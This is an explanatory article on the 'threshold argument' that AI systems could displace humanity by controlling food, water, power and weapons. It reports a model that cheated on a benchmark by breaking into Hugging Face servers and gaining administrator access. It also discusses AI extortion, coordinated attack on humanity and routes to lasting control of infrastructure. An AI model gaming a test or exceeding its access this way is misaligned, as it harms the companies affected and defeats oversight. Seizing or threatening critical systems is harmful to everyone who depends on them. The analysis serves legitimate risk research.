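# Could AI systems displace humanity by controlling what people need to survive? The threshold argument and its assumptions

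## What does the threshold argument say?

The threshold argument is about how artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or its control over its own future. The present human population depends on a few large systems: food supply, water, electricity, medicine, and the chains of command that keep weapons from going off. If AI systems came to control enough of these, they could drastically reduce the population. According to the argument, they could then kill the survivors or permanently shut them out of power. The threshold is the point at which AI systems control enough to cause that drastic reduction.

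"Threshold argument" appears to be a label for reasoning found in several works, with no single canonical text. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposed that an AI system could be catastrophic without being able to rule the world. The nearest match in wording is *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper which describes AI systems beyond human control "controlling critical systems, diverting essential resources" and damaging the natural systems that people depend on. Philosophers have also published formal arguments with similar conclusions.

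The argument is about AI systems that are more capable than today's and trusted with far more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), a news explainer, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also cites recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

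### Existential catastrophe, takeover and survival-critical systems

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which places disasters on two scales, scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly they affect them). Existential catastrophes lie at the far end of both scales, since they affect all or almost all future generations. A terrible pandemic that eventually passes is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

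*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classifies three outcomes as existential. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* is left, so a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, even one quite unlike today's. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic way to get it back. This could happen even to a population that is large, healthy and rich.

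These outcomes can overlap, and they don't have to occur in a fixed order. Disempowerment may begin without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that disruption does not imply collapse and that collapse does not imply extinction, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the next. Permanence also needs its own evidence, because even a century of ruin would not prove that recovery was impossible.

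Other writers count different outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but people still run their own lives. Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, treats extinction as one form of disempowerment. Including more outcomes leaves an argument with less to prove, because any one of them is enough.

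Takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world that people cannot reverse. This includes cases where people hand over control. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word more narrowly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. AI systems might rule over living humans, or they might kill everyone and then break down, leaving nobody in charge.

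The idea of a survival-critical system comes from general research on global catastrophes. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues call a system critical if disturbing it "beyond a certain limit or scale" could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Their list runs from physical conditions such as sunlight, through the workings of cells and bodies, up to ecological and social systems. The threshold argument is mostly about the upper end of this list, where people have built and now operate the systems that provide food, health care, water and power. It adds the command of weapons, which people don't need to survive but whose misuse could kill on the same scale as a failed food supply. So "survival-critical" covers systems that are deadly when misused as well as systems that are deadly when they stop working.

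### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Control. AI systems come to control enough survival-critical systems.
2. Lethality. Control on that scale is enough to kill most people.
3. Use. AI systems turn the power against people, by design or as a side effect of something else they are doing.
4. No rescue. People cannot stop it in time.
5. Finality. Once most people are dead, the result is extinction, or the permanent displacement of those who remain.
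6. Independence. The AI systems can last without the people they replace.

Control depends on access, which is distinct from intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system may excel at mathematics or programming yet have little influence outside the setting in which people use it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review of objections from the popular press, reports the same point as a reason for calm: even a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly everything, can do physical harm only if it has access to the right infrastructure. Conversely, Vold and Harris, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, note that a much narrower system might be dangerous if its one domain were critical enough, such as stock markets or military decisions.

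Lethality depends on how severe a failure is and how far it spreads. Avin and colleagues give the example of a regional crop failure, which falls far short of a global catastrophe. In the severe cases, the failure spreads around the world through the atmosphere, transport links or digital networks. They also remark that the food and health systems help keep the population at its current size. This implies that the Earth would support fewer people if those systems failed everywhere, but it doesn't establish how many fewer, or whether the Earth would support anyone at all.

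The premise called Use covers AI systems that are indifferent to people as well as those that attack them. Vold and Harris repeat Russell's thought experiment in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine succeeds, but the chemical reaction consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the air. This could happen even if the machine were not hostile to people and had no plan that involved them.

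No rescue and Finality concern different moments. Sienicki and Sienicki separate intervention, which prevents or interrupts a catastrophe, from preservation and recovery, which decide what is left of humanity afterwards. Humanity might survive even if intervention fails completely. Sotala describes an AI system that acts too early, on a plan that ends in "merely" hundreds of millions of deaths. That would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe unless something further went wrong.

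Unlike the other premises, independence concerns what AI systems themselves need. They run on electricity and on chips that wear out, and people currently supply both. A system that destroyed its suppliers would need another way to keep running. It is not obvious that the argument needs this premise, because humanity would still be extinct if the system failed a month after the last person died.

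### Ability and outcome

The term "threshold argument" is used for arguments with two different conclusions. The weak conclusion is that AI systems would be able to cause an existential catastrophe, and the strong one is that the catastrophe would happen. Researchers often study one without the other. For example, a member of a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in Scientific American that the team examined whether AI could wipe out humanity and set aside whether it would try.

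Whether the weak conclusion requires the No rescue premise depends on the definition of "ability". On Dung's strict definition, an AI system is capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed were it to try, just as Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player at chess even on a day when he chooses to lose. On a looser definition, a non-negligible chance of success is enough. If people could reliably stop an attempt, an AI system would lack the ability in Dung's sense, however many power stations it ran, but it might still have it in the looser sense.

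| Premise | Weak conclusion: AI could do it | Strong conclusion: it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Needed | Needed |
| Lethality | Needed | Needed |
| Use | Not needed | Needed |
| No rescue | Needed on the strict sense of "could" | Needed |
| Finality | Needed, unless mass death alone is the claim | Needed |
| Independence | Depends on the endpoint | Depends on the endpoint |

Independence gets the same entry twice because it concerns what happens after the deaths. AI systems can rule the survivors permanently only if they keep running, but human extinction may not require that. Independence could also matter indirectly, through Use, because a system that would fail without its human maintainers might have a reason to keep them alive.

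Bales uses a distinction from the philosophy of power to examine the gap between the two conclusions. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, while power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A person under someone else's illegitimate power is worse off by definition, but someone can gain power-to without making others worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and standing, and the patients gain as well. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, which is a point about power-to. Anyone who argues directly from "AI will gain power" to "people will lose it" is therefore using "power" in two different senses.

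The threshold argument is less exposed to this mistake than most, because its starting point is already close to power-over. Whoever controls a country's water can make demands of the people who drink it. The argument still needs a step from holding such power to exercising it. Bales notes that some philosophers object to such power even if it is never exercised. On Philip Pettit's account, the ability to control people at will is enough for domination, and Robert Sparrow has applied this idea to AI. If they are right, the weak conclusion already describes a loss of freedom, but it describes an existential catastrophe only if that condition is also permanent and deep enough to count as disempowerment.

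### How to test a premise

A premise is essential if the conclusion doesn't follow from the other premises alone. Testing this means removing the premise from the argument, which doesn't require assuming that it is false. The result depends on which conclusion is being tested, because a strong conclusion may need a premise that a weak one doesn't. For example, removing Use doesn't affect the support for the claim about ability, but the prediction no longer follows.

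If a premise is dropped, the remaining ones sometimes support a weaker conclusion. Without Finality, they support only a catastrophe that kills most people and perhaps goes no further. Preventing it would still be worth almost any effort, but the argument would no longer prove extinction. A weaker premise might also be enough for some conclusions. Lethality concerns the deaths of most people, but an argument for disempowerment alone might need far fewer deaths, or only a credible threat of them.

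The test measures how much the argument depends on a premise, not how doubtful the premise is. Some premises that the argument needs are close to trivial. Other premises may be very implausible but make no difference to the conclusion, so a defender of the argument can drop them without weakening it.

Cappelen and colleagues use a similar procedure to identify ways humanity could survive. Each premise that fails gives a "survival story": the science proves too hard, governments ban the research, the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. They point out that negating a premise of Dung's argument also gives such a story. This shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to say which story will come true.

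Showing that an argument fails does not show that its conclusion is false, however. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one pathway reduces only the risk from that pathway. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken markets, institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. No AI system takes over in this scenario, so disproving Control would not rule it out.

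### Two published arguments

Karina Vold and Daniel Harris wrote their version because, in their view, authors had rarely if ever set out the structure of this old worry explicitly. They name it the control problem argument, and it has four premises with conclusions drawn along the way:

- P1. Someone could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligence, people included.
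- P2. People may be unable to control a system with that advantage. So (C1) someone could build an AI system that people cannot control.
- P3. How capable a system is does not settle what its goals are. So (C2) the uncontrollable system could have goals at odds with human values.
- P4. AI systems are likely to converge on intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that work against human interests. So (C3) someone could build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

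Vold and Harris take the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom but define it more loosely. Bostrom means a lead large enough for complete world domination, while Vold and Harris mean an ability well above the human level in the domains that matter. Their conclusion is a modest form of the weak one. It concerns what someone could build and does not claim that anyone will build it.

The argument moves from power to catastrophe at the very end, between P4 and C3. The steps before P4 establish only an uncontrollable system with alien goals, and P4 adds a conflict of interests. Interests often conflict without threatening anyone's existence, so a reader has to add something like Lethality and Finality to reach an existential threat. Vold and Harris supply these by illustration, chiefly with Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth's resources, including the ones people live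 on, into paperclips. They acknowledge that both critical discussion and compelling examples are scarce at this step. They judge the risk to be of very low probability and dependent on what such a system could physically change in the world. They also call the risk indirect, because none of the scenarios has an AI system killing the whole population outright. The system would instead remove the conditions for human life.

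Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, argues for something much stronger, namely that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is a chain:

- P1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
- P2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, someone will.
- P3. If someone does, some of this AI will be misaligned, with goals other than the ones its designers intended.
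- P4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity for good.
- P5. If it tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. P1 and P2 together imply the weak conclusion, that AI with the ability will exist. Adding the other three premises gives the strong conclusion, and P4 plays the same role as Use.

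P5 appears to be the step from power to catastrophe. Dung acknowledges that it is almost a tautology. Being capable of something is defined as succeeding if one tries, so an AI system that is capable and tries must succeed, and the only open question is whether it does so before the deadline. P5 passes the load-bearing test because the conclusion does not follow without it, but there is almost nothing in it to dispute.

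The main assumption in P1 lies in the word "capable", which covers Control, No rescue and the permanence that Finality requires. Dung argues that people dominate other mammals through superior cognition, and that a sufficiently superior kind of being would normally be able to dominate people in turn. AI would also be fast and tireless, and could be copied in great numbers. Dung treats the possibility that people might voluntarily give AI control over critical infrastructure as one more supporting consideration, whereas the threshold argument makes it the opening premise. Dung then answers two objections to P1: that an economic or military disaster might halt technological progress, and that current methods might never produce general intelligence. Both concern whether anyone can build such AI. Dung takes it to be clear that such AI could disempower humanity once it existed.

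Dung's argument does not include Lethality, because people can be disempowered without anyone dying. Dung discusses extinction only afterwards, suggesting that it is the most likely form disempowerment would take. AI could use the resources people need, killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference, and it is hard to see why an advanced AI system that does not rely on human labour would keep disempowered people alive. The condition that the system does not rely on human labour is the Independence premise, which Dung mentions only in passing.

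Vold and Harris rely on an example for this step, and Dung settles it largely by definition. Others treat it just as briefly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, organises the case around four questions. One is why AI systems with power would cause a catastrophe, and the survey answers it in three sentences. AI systems and people might compete for resources and influence, and the outcome could be catastrophic if the systems had "sufficient power". Cappelen and colleagues argue from the premise that AI systems will become "extremely powerful", which they define as having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. Defining the systems as "capable", or their power as "sufficient", doesn't establish how much power they would need. Bales, writing alone, calls the move from AI empowerment to human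 disempowerment comparatively neglected, and finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power.

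## How much power would be enough?

Writers on AI risk have proposed at least four thresholds. Nick Bostrom sets the threshold at the power to dominate the world, and Kaj Sotala at the power to cause a global disaster. Andrew Critch and David Krueger set it at the power to change the Earth in ways people could not stop. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with ordinary human skills would be enough if their numbers rivalled humanity's.

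### Domination and disaster

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sets the threshold at a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for world domination. An AI system with that lead could prevail over all governments and all other AI systems combined, whether or not anyone died in the process.

Sotala considers this requirement needlessly strong, because an AI system could destroy itself and most of humanity without ever dominating anything. Sotala's 2019 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a lower level, "major strategic advantage", which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophic risk here is one that might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people.

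A system could reach this level with only a few abilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. For some disasters, it wouldn't need to surpass people at anything. A person with ordinary abilities could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's missiles.

Ten million deaths is a low bar for the threshold argument, though. It is roughly one person in eight hundred, while the Lethality premise requires the deaths of most people, or more than four billion. An AI system might have a major strategic advantage and still fall short by a factor of four hundred. Sotala suggests that a smaller disaster might lead to a larger one by causing "global turbulence", a period in which institutions struggle and long-term planning becomes harder. Another out-of-control AI project might then do even more damage.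 This is a reason to fear the smaller disaster, but it doesn't show that the AI system behind it had the power to end humanity.

### Changes that people cannot stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define their threshold by an AI system's effects on the world. They call a system prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

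- Impact. The transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- Unstoppability. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Merely altering its character would not count as stopping it.

The clause about agreement makes the definition strict. People often fail to prevent things because they disagree, but a system that a united humanity could stop is not prepotent, even if humanity is in fact divided. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that AI might also lead to a human extinction that people could have prevented at any point but didn't. They set that case aside, but it matters for the threshold argument because an AI system that people could stop in principle might still kill them in practice.

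Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in independent research. Such a system might build prepotent successors, or expand its own activities until people could no more resist them than wild animals can resist human industry. The second is replication speed, which means multiplying and consuming physical resources faster than civilisation could respond. They compare this to a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than its host because it only has to get past the immune system. The third is social acumen, or skill at manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. They point out that one person's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

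These comparisons show that such power is possible in principle, but not how close any AI system is to having it. Critch and Krueger chose them partly to avoid relying on superintelligence, which includes many skills that a dangerous system might not need. They define "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so it need not be a single agent with a plan. An entire economy of competing software could be prepotent even if no part of it aimed at control.

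A prepotent system need not be deadly, and people might still be able to steer its effects. But Critch and Krueger expect most unstoppable transformations to end in human extinction, because human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of conditions. They call a system "misaligned prepotent AI" if humanity could not survive its deployment.

### Karnofsky's population argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could literally defeat humanity by killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. The systems would not have to be much cleverer than people, as long as each could do what a person could do while working remotely from a computer. The danger comes from their numbers, which Karnofsky derives from the gap between the cost of creating an AI system and the cost of running it.

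Developers create a model by training it, which takes an enormous amount of computation. They can then use the same hardware to run copies. Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for estimates of how much computation it would take to train a model and to run it, and supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. The estimates are in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer.

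- Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years.

The computing power that created the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces. The number of copies might then grow into the billions if they earned money to rent more hardware or found ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

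Both inputs came from wide ranges. The computation assumed for running each copy was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the computation assumed for training was a figure consistent with human-level AI arriving early. Karnofsky notes that a later arrival would have meant even more copies. But the number of copies is proportional to the training computation, so a developer who reached human-level AI with a thousandth as much could use that amount to run only about 300,000 copies for a year.

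Since 2022, developers have built up large stocks of chips just for running models, so the size of a training run is no longer the best guide to the number of copies they could run. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from the chips instead. It estimates that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, they could support about 1.2 million copies around the clock.

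The same calculation for the whole world gives about 40 million copies, using the total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million. But world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace it would be enough for more than 300 million copies within two years.

The running cost has also become harder to estimate, because many models now improve their answers by reasoning at length, which uses more computation for every task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, applies this to Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI's o3 model could cost about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test. If the first human-level systems were that expensive, the post concludes, a sudden swarm of them would be much less plausible. It estimates that leading models will cost about a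 thousand times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce the number of copies from 300 million to 300,000. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also conclude that the shift to longer reasoning would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems.

The reduction might not last long. In the comments on the January post, the writer Gwern replied that developers can use expensive reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which then reaches the same answers cheaply. Game-playing programs became both superhuman and cheap to run this way. Prices so far support the reply. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If human-level systems followed the same trend, a thousandfold cost penalty would disappear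 in under three years.

Neither calculation shows how much work a copy does. Epoch AI tried two ways of comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with human workers, both based on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Matching the model's daily output to the speed of human thought gave about 80 million workers. Counting the tokens it needed for software tasks that take people an hour gave between 2.4 million and 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval, for one company in 2025, was about the same as Karnofsky's figure, but the estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do, while Karnofsky's argument assumes the full range of human skills.

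Even a reliable count of AI systems would not establish how much power they had. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. The worry is reasonable, but the comparison relies on intuition, and a population with no territory, factories or weapons would have to acquire them or find allies who had them.

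### Destroying, ruling and threatening

The four standards differ in what an AI system would have to achieve and in what people could do about it.

| Standard | Enough to kill most people? | Could people stop it? | Must the AI system survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Very probably, though it need not kill anyone | No | Yes |
| Major strategic advantage | Not necessarily | Perhaps | No |
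| Prepotent AI | Not by definition | No, even if they all agreed | No, if its effects continue without it |
| A population rivalling humanity's | Yes, if Karnofsky is right | No, if the copies act together | Yes, if the aim is to hold people captive |

Destroying usually takes less power than ruling, because a ruler has to overcome every rival, withstand retaliation and keep people obedient for as long as the rule lasts, while a destroyer has to succeed only once and doesn't need to survive the attempt. Several countries have enough nuclear weapons to devastate much of the world, but none of them can govern it. Defences can also work against one threat and fail against the other. Sotala observes that some safeguards might keep an AI system from gaining a decisive advantage but not from gaining a major one.

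The comparison between destroying humanity and ruling it may change if the destruction has to be complete. A ruler can ignore a remote island whose inhabitants pose no threat, but extinction requires that they die too. An AI system might therefore have enough power to kill most people but not enough to kill or govern the rest. This would satisfy the Lethality premise without establishing Finality.

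An AI system that can cause destruction can also control people by threatening it. A threat works when giving in would harm the target less than refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists several things that affect whether a threat is feasible, including the harm to the target, the losses to whoever carries it out, and the size of the demand. Control of a system people need to survive makes the possible harm enormous. A government facing the loss of its country's food supply might accept almost any demand that would do less harm.

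The threat is less believable if carrying it out would also harm the AI system. A system that shut down a country's electricity might also shut itself down, and a government that knew this might refuse to give in. Sotala similarly argues that as long as AI systems and people depend on the same economy, indiscriminate attacks endanger both. A system that could harm its opponents selectively, or rebuild what it had destroyed, could attack at less risk to itself, which would also make its threats more believable.

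Sotala thinks an AI system with only a major advantage might use extortion and threats of limited harm to gain resources. This would be easier if people could not trace the system, or if it controlled an organisation that they could not attack without killing many bystanders. Karnofsky imagines AI systems with a secure base and enough destructive power that governments hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. In these ways, a major advantage could grow towards a decisive one without mass deaths.

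### Defenders and rivals

None of these standards is a fixed amount of power. Sotala notes that how capable an attacker must be in biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. The same holds for cyberattacks. An AI system could fall below the threshold because people improved their defences, or rise above it, with no change in its own abilities, because people had come to depend on it more. Critch and Krueger allow for a system that becomes prepotent only after deployment.

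Power also depends on what rivals have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the belief that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate the rest. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have very little advantage over one at level 29. Perhaps no single step is large enough to bring dominance, though people who expect a decisive advantage often seem to assume that at some level, AI will beat any weaker AI, even AI just one level below. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software cannot produce quickly if robotics lags behind.

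A large lead would be difficult to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence of diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. Competitors can also train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would reliably keep out the most capable states. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The hardware is also spread among many owners. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that the leading developers' combined share of the world's AI computing power was probably under half.

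Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these considerations as conclusive. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could put the leader far ahead of everyone else. But they argue that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a country not to race, but it does not weaken the threshold argument, because the AI systems themselves might hold the advantage.

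A balance of power between rivals with nearly equal AI protects people only if some of the AI systems remain on people's side. Karnofsky dismisses the hope for such a balance for this reason. If AI systems everywhere had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to coordinate, the outcome would depend on their combined strength relative to humanity's.

The argument thus depends heavily on coordination. Karnofsky assumes from the start that designers consistently build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether those systems would win. In a footnote, he suggests that they might coordinate by email. Being able to communicate is not enough, since rival governments can also communicate. Copies of a single model might well share goals, but it is less clear that systems from competing companies and countries would. If they didn't, 300 million copies could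 be many factions, some of them allied with people.

Rivalry among AI systems could keep any one of them from ruling the world, but it could also bring on an attack against humanity sooner, from a system with much less power. Sotala considers two systems that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak systems turn on humanity early because each expects a stronger competitor to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

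## How could AI systems come to control what people need to live?

The Control premise could come true in four main ways. Operators could hand control to AI, or AI could break into the networks that run the systems, act through people it had persuaded or paid, or come to own or manage the companies in charge.

### How critical systems depend on one another

Avin and colleagues' 2018 classification describes each global catastrophic risk by the critical systems it disturbs, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* summarises the classification's critical systems as a hierarchy, in which ecological and social systems rely on lower-level ones, such as the planet's physical and chemical cycles. A failure at one level therefore damages everything above it but can leave the levels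 below intact. If every power station shut down, rain would still fall and crops would still grow, though farmers would struggle to harvest them and get them to cities.

Essential systems also depend on one another. Waterworks need electricity for their pumps, many power stations need water for cooling, and hospitals need both. During a cold spell in Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped some natural gas facilities, which left power stations short of fuel. Many towns also lost water pressure. US energy officials now use AI to model such connections, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

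An AI system that controlled the electricity supply would therefore have power over most of the other systems without needing to capture each one separately. But AI needs electricity too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, points out that data centres depend on power, water and telecommunications, while those services are coming to depend on AI.

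Weapons are a partial exception. Armed forces have their own generators and communication links, so an AI system that controlled the civilian grid would still need another way to gain control of weapons.

### Access, disruption and lasting control

An AI system has access to a power grid if it can get into the computers that run the grid. It causes a disruption if it stops the supply of power until people restore it. It has lasting control if it decides whether the supply runs and people cannot take that decision back from it. The threshold argument requires lasting control, because most people can live through a short failure of almost any system that supplies what they need.

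An AI system could have lasting control of the grid without running it well, because preventing everyone else from running it would be enough to deprive people of electricity. To bargain, the system would also have to be able to turn the supply back on.

An AI system can gain deep access to a company's systems without gaining lasting control of them, as an incident in July 2026 showed. While OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark, a model looking for a way to cheat broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already found and contained the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the model had gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Hugging Face closed the ways in, rebuilt the affected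 machines and replaced its credentials.

An AI system might run a whole country's power grid and still obey its operators. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which could happen with a system that runs nothing important. The threshold argument requires AI systems to control what people need and to be outside human control at the same time.

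### Operators hand over control

An AI system can gain control without an attack if it is useful enough for operators to rely on and trusted enough for them to let it act. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They compare this with the experience of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

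They also expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. This could make a handover permanent. For example, a water company that lost its trained operators years ago may have to leave its AI system running because it no longer has people who can do the work.

There appears to be no official public count of the AI agents that operate power, water, health or military systems. Officials mostly describe AI that assists people. Federal News Network reports that AI helps officials find weaknesses in the power grid. The US Department of Energy has built a testbed called Mjölnir, where utilities can see how an AI model behaves under attack before deciding where to use it. On the department's Stormbreaker platform, users make a task progressively harder until the model fails. Utilities that need such tools are presumably still deciding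 how much to entrust to AI.

In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most of them help clinicians interpret scans, so the software can influence diagnoses but does not control hospitals. As for weapons, Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. The American and Chinese presidents said in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily verify such statements, and they do not rule out AI that advises the people who decide.

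Actual use may go further than the official descriptions suggest. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

The STAMP/STPA study explains how a handover could go wrong even if the AI system never tried to seize control. It applies a method that engineers already use in safety-critical industries. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw the system as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and sensors report back. Next they look for unsafe commands and the reasons a controller might give them. The controller's rules might be inadequate, for example,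 its picture of the process might be wrong, or information might arrive too late. An AI system managing a reservoir could rely on a faulty gauge and keep releasing water when the level was already low.

The study emphasizes that such a system can become dangerous even when every part works exactly as its designers intended. It also describes how small degradations can add up until the operators lose control. But it covers only a simple arrangement with one controller, not groups of AI agents or systems that modify themselves, and its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. It is also unclear whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. The study is therefore better evidence about how control of a single plant could fail than about how AI systems could gain control of a country's infrastructure.

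Operators can prevent a handover from becoming lasting control by requiring human approval for important commands, installing safety equipment that works independently of the AI system, and keeping staff who can take over. Widespread handover would also require thousands of separate decisions, because thousands of companies and public bodies run the world's power and water systems. But if most of them bought their AI from the same few developers, one model could end up running many of these systems. Pendleton and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2024 about a handful of cloud computing companies, and many services have since failed together in several large outages.

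### AI breaks into networks

Breaking in requires the skill to find a way in, enough time to use it, and defenders who don't notice or can't respond, but it doesn't require anyone's trust. AI models' skill at breaking in rose very quickly during 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by letting them attack simulated ones. One simulation, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

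In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

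| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

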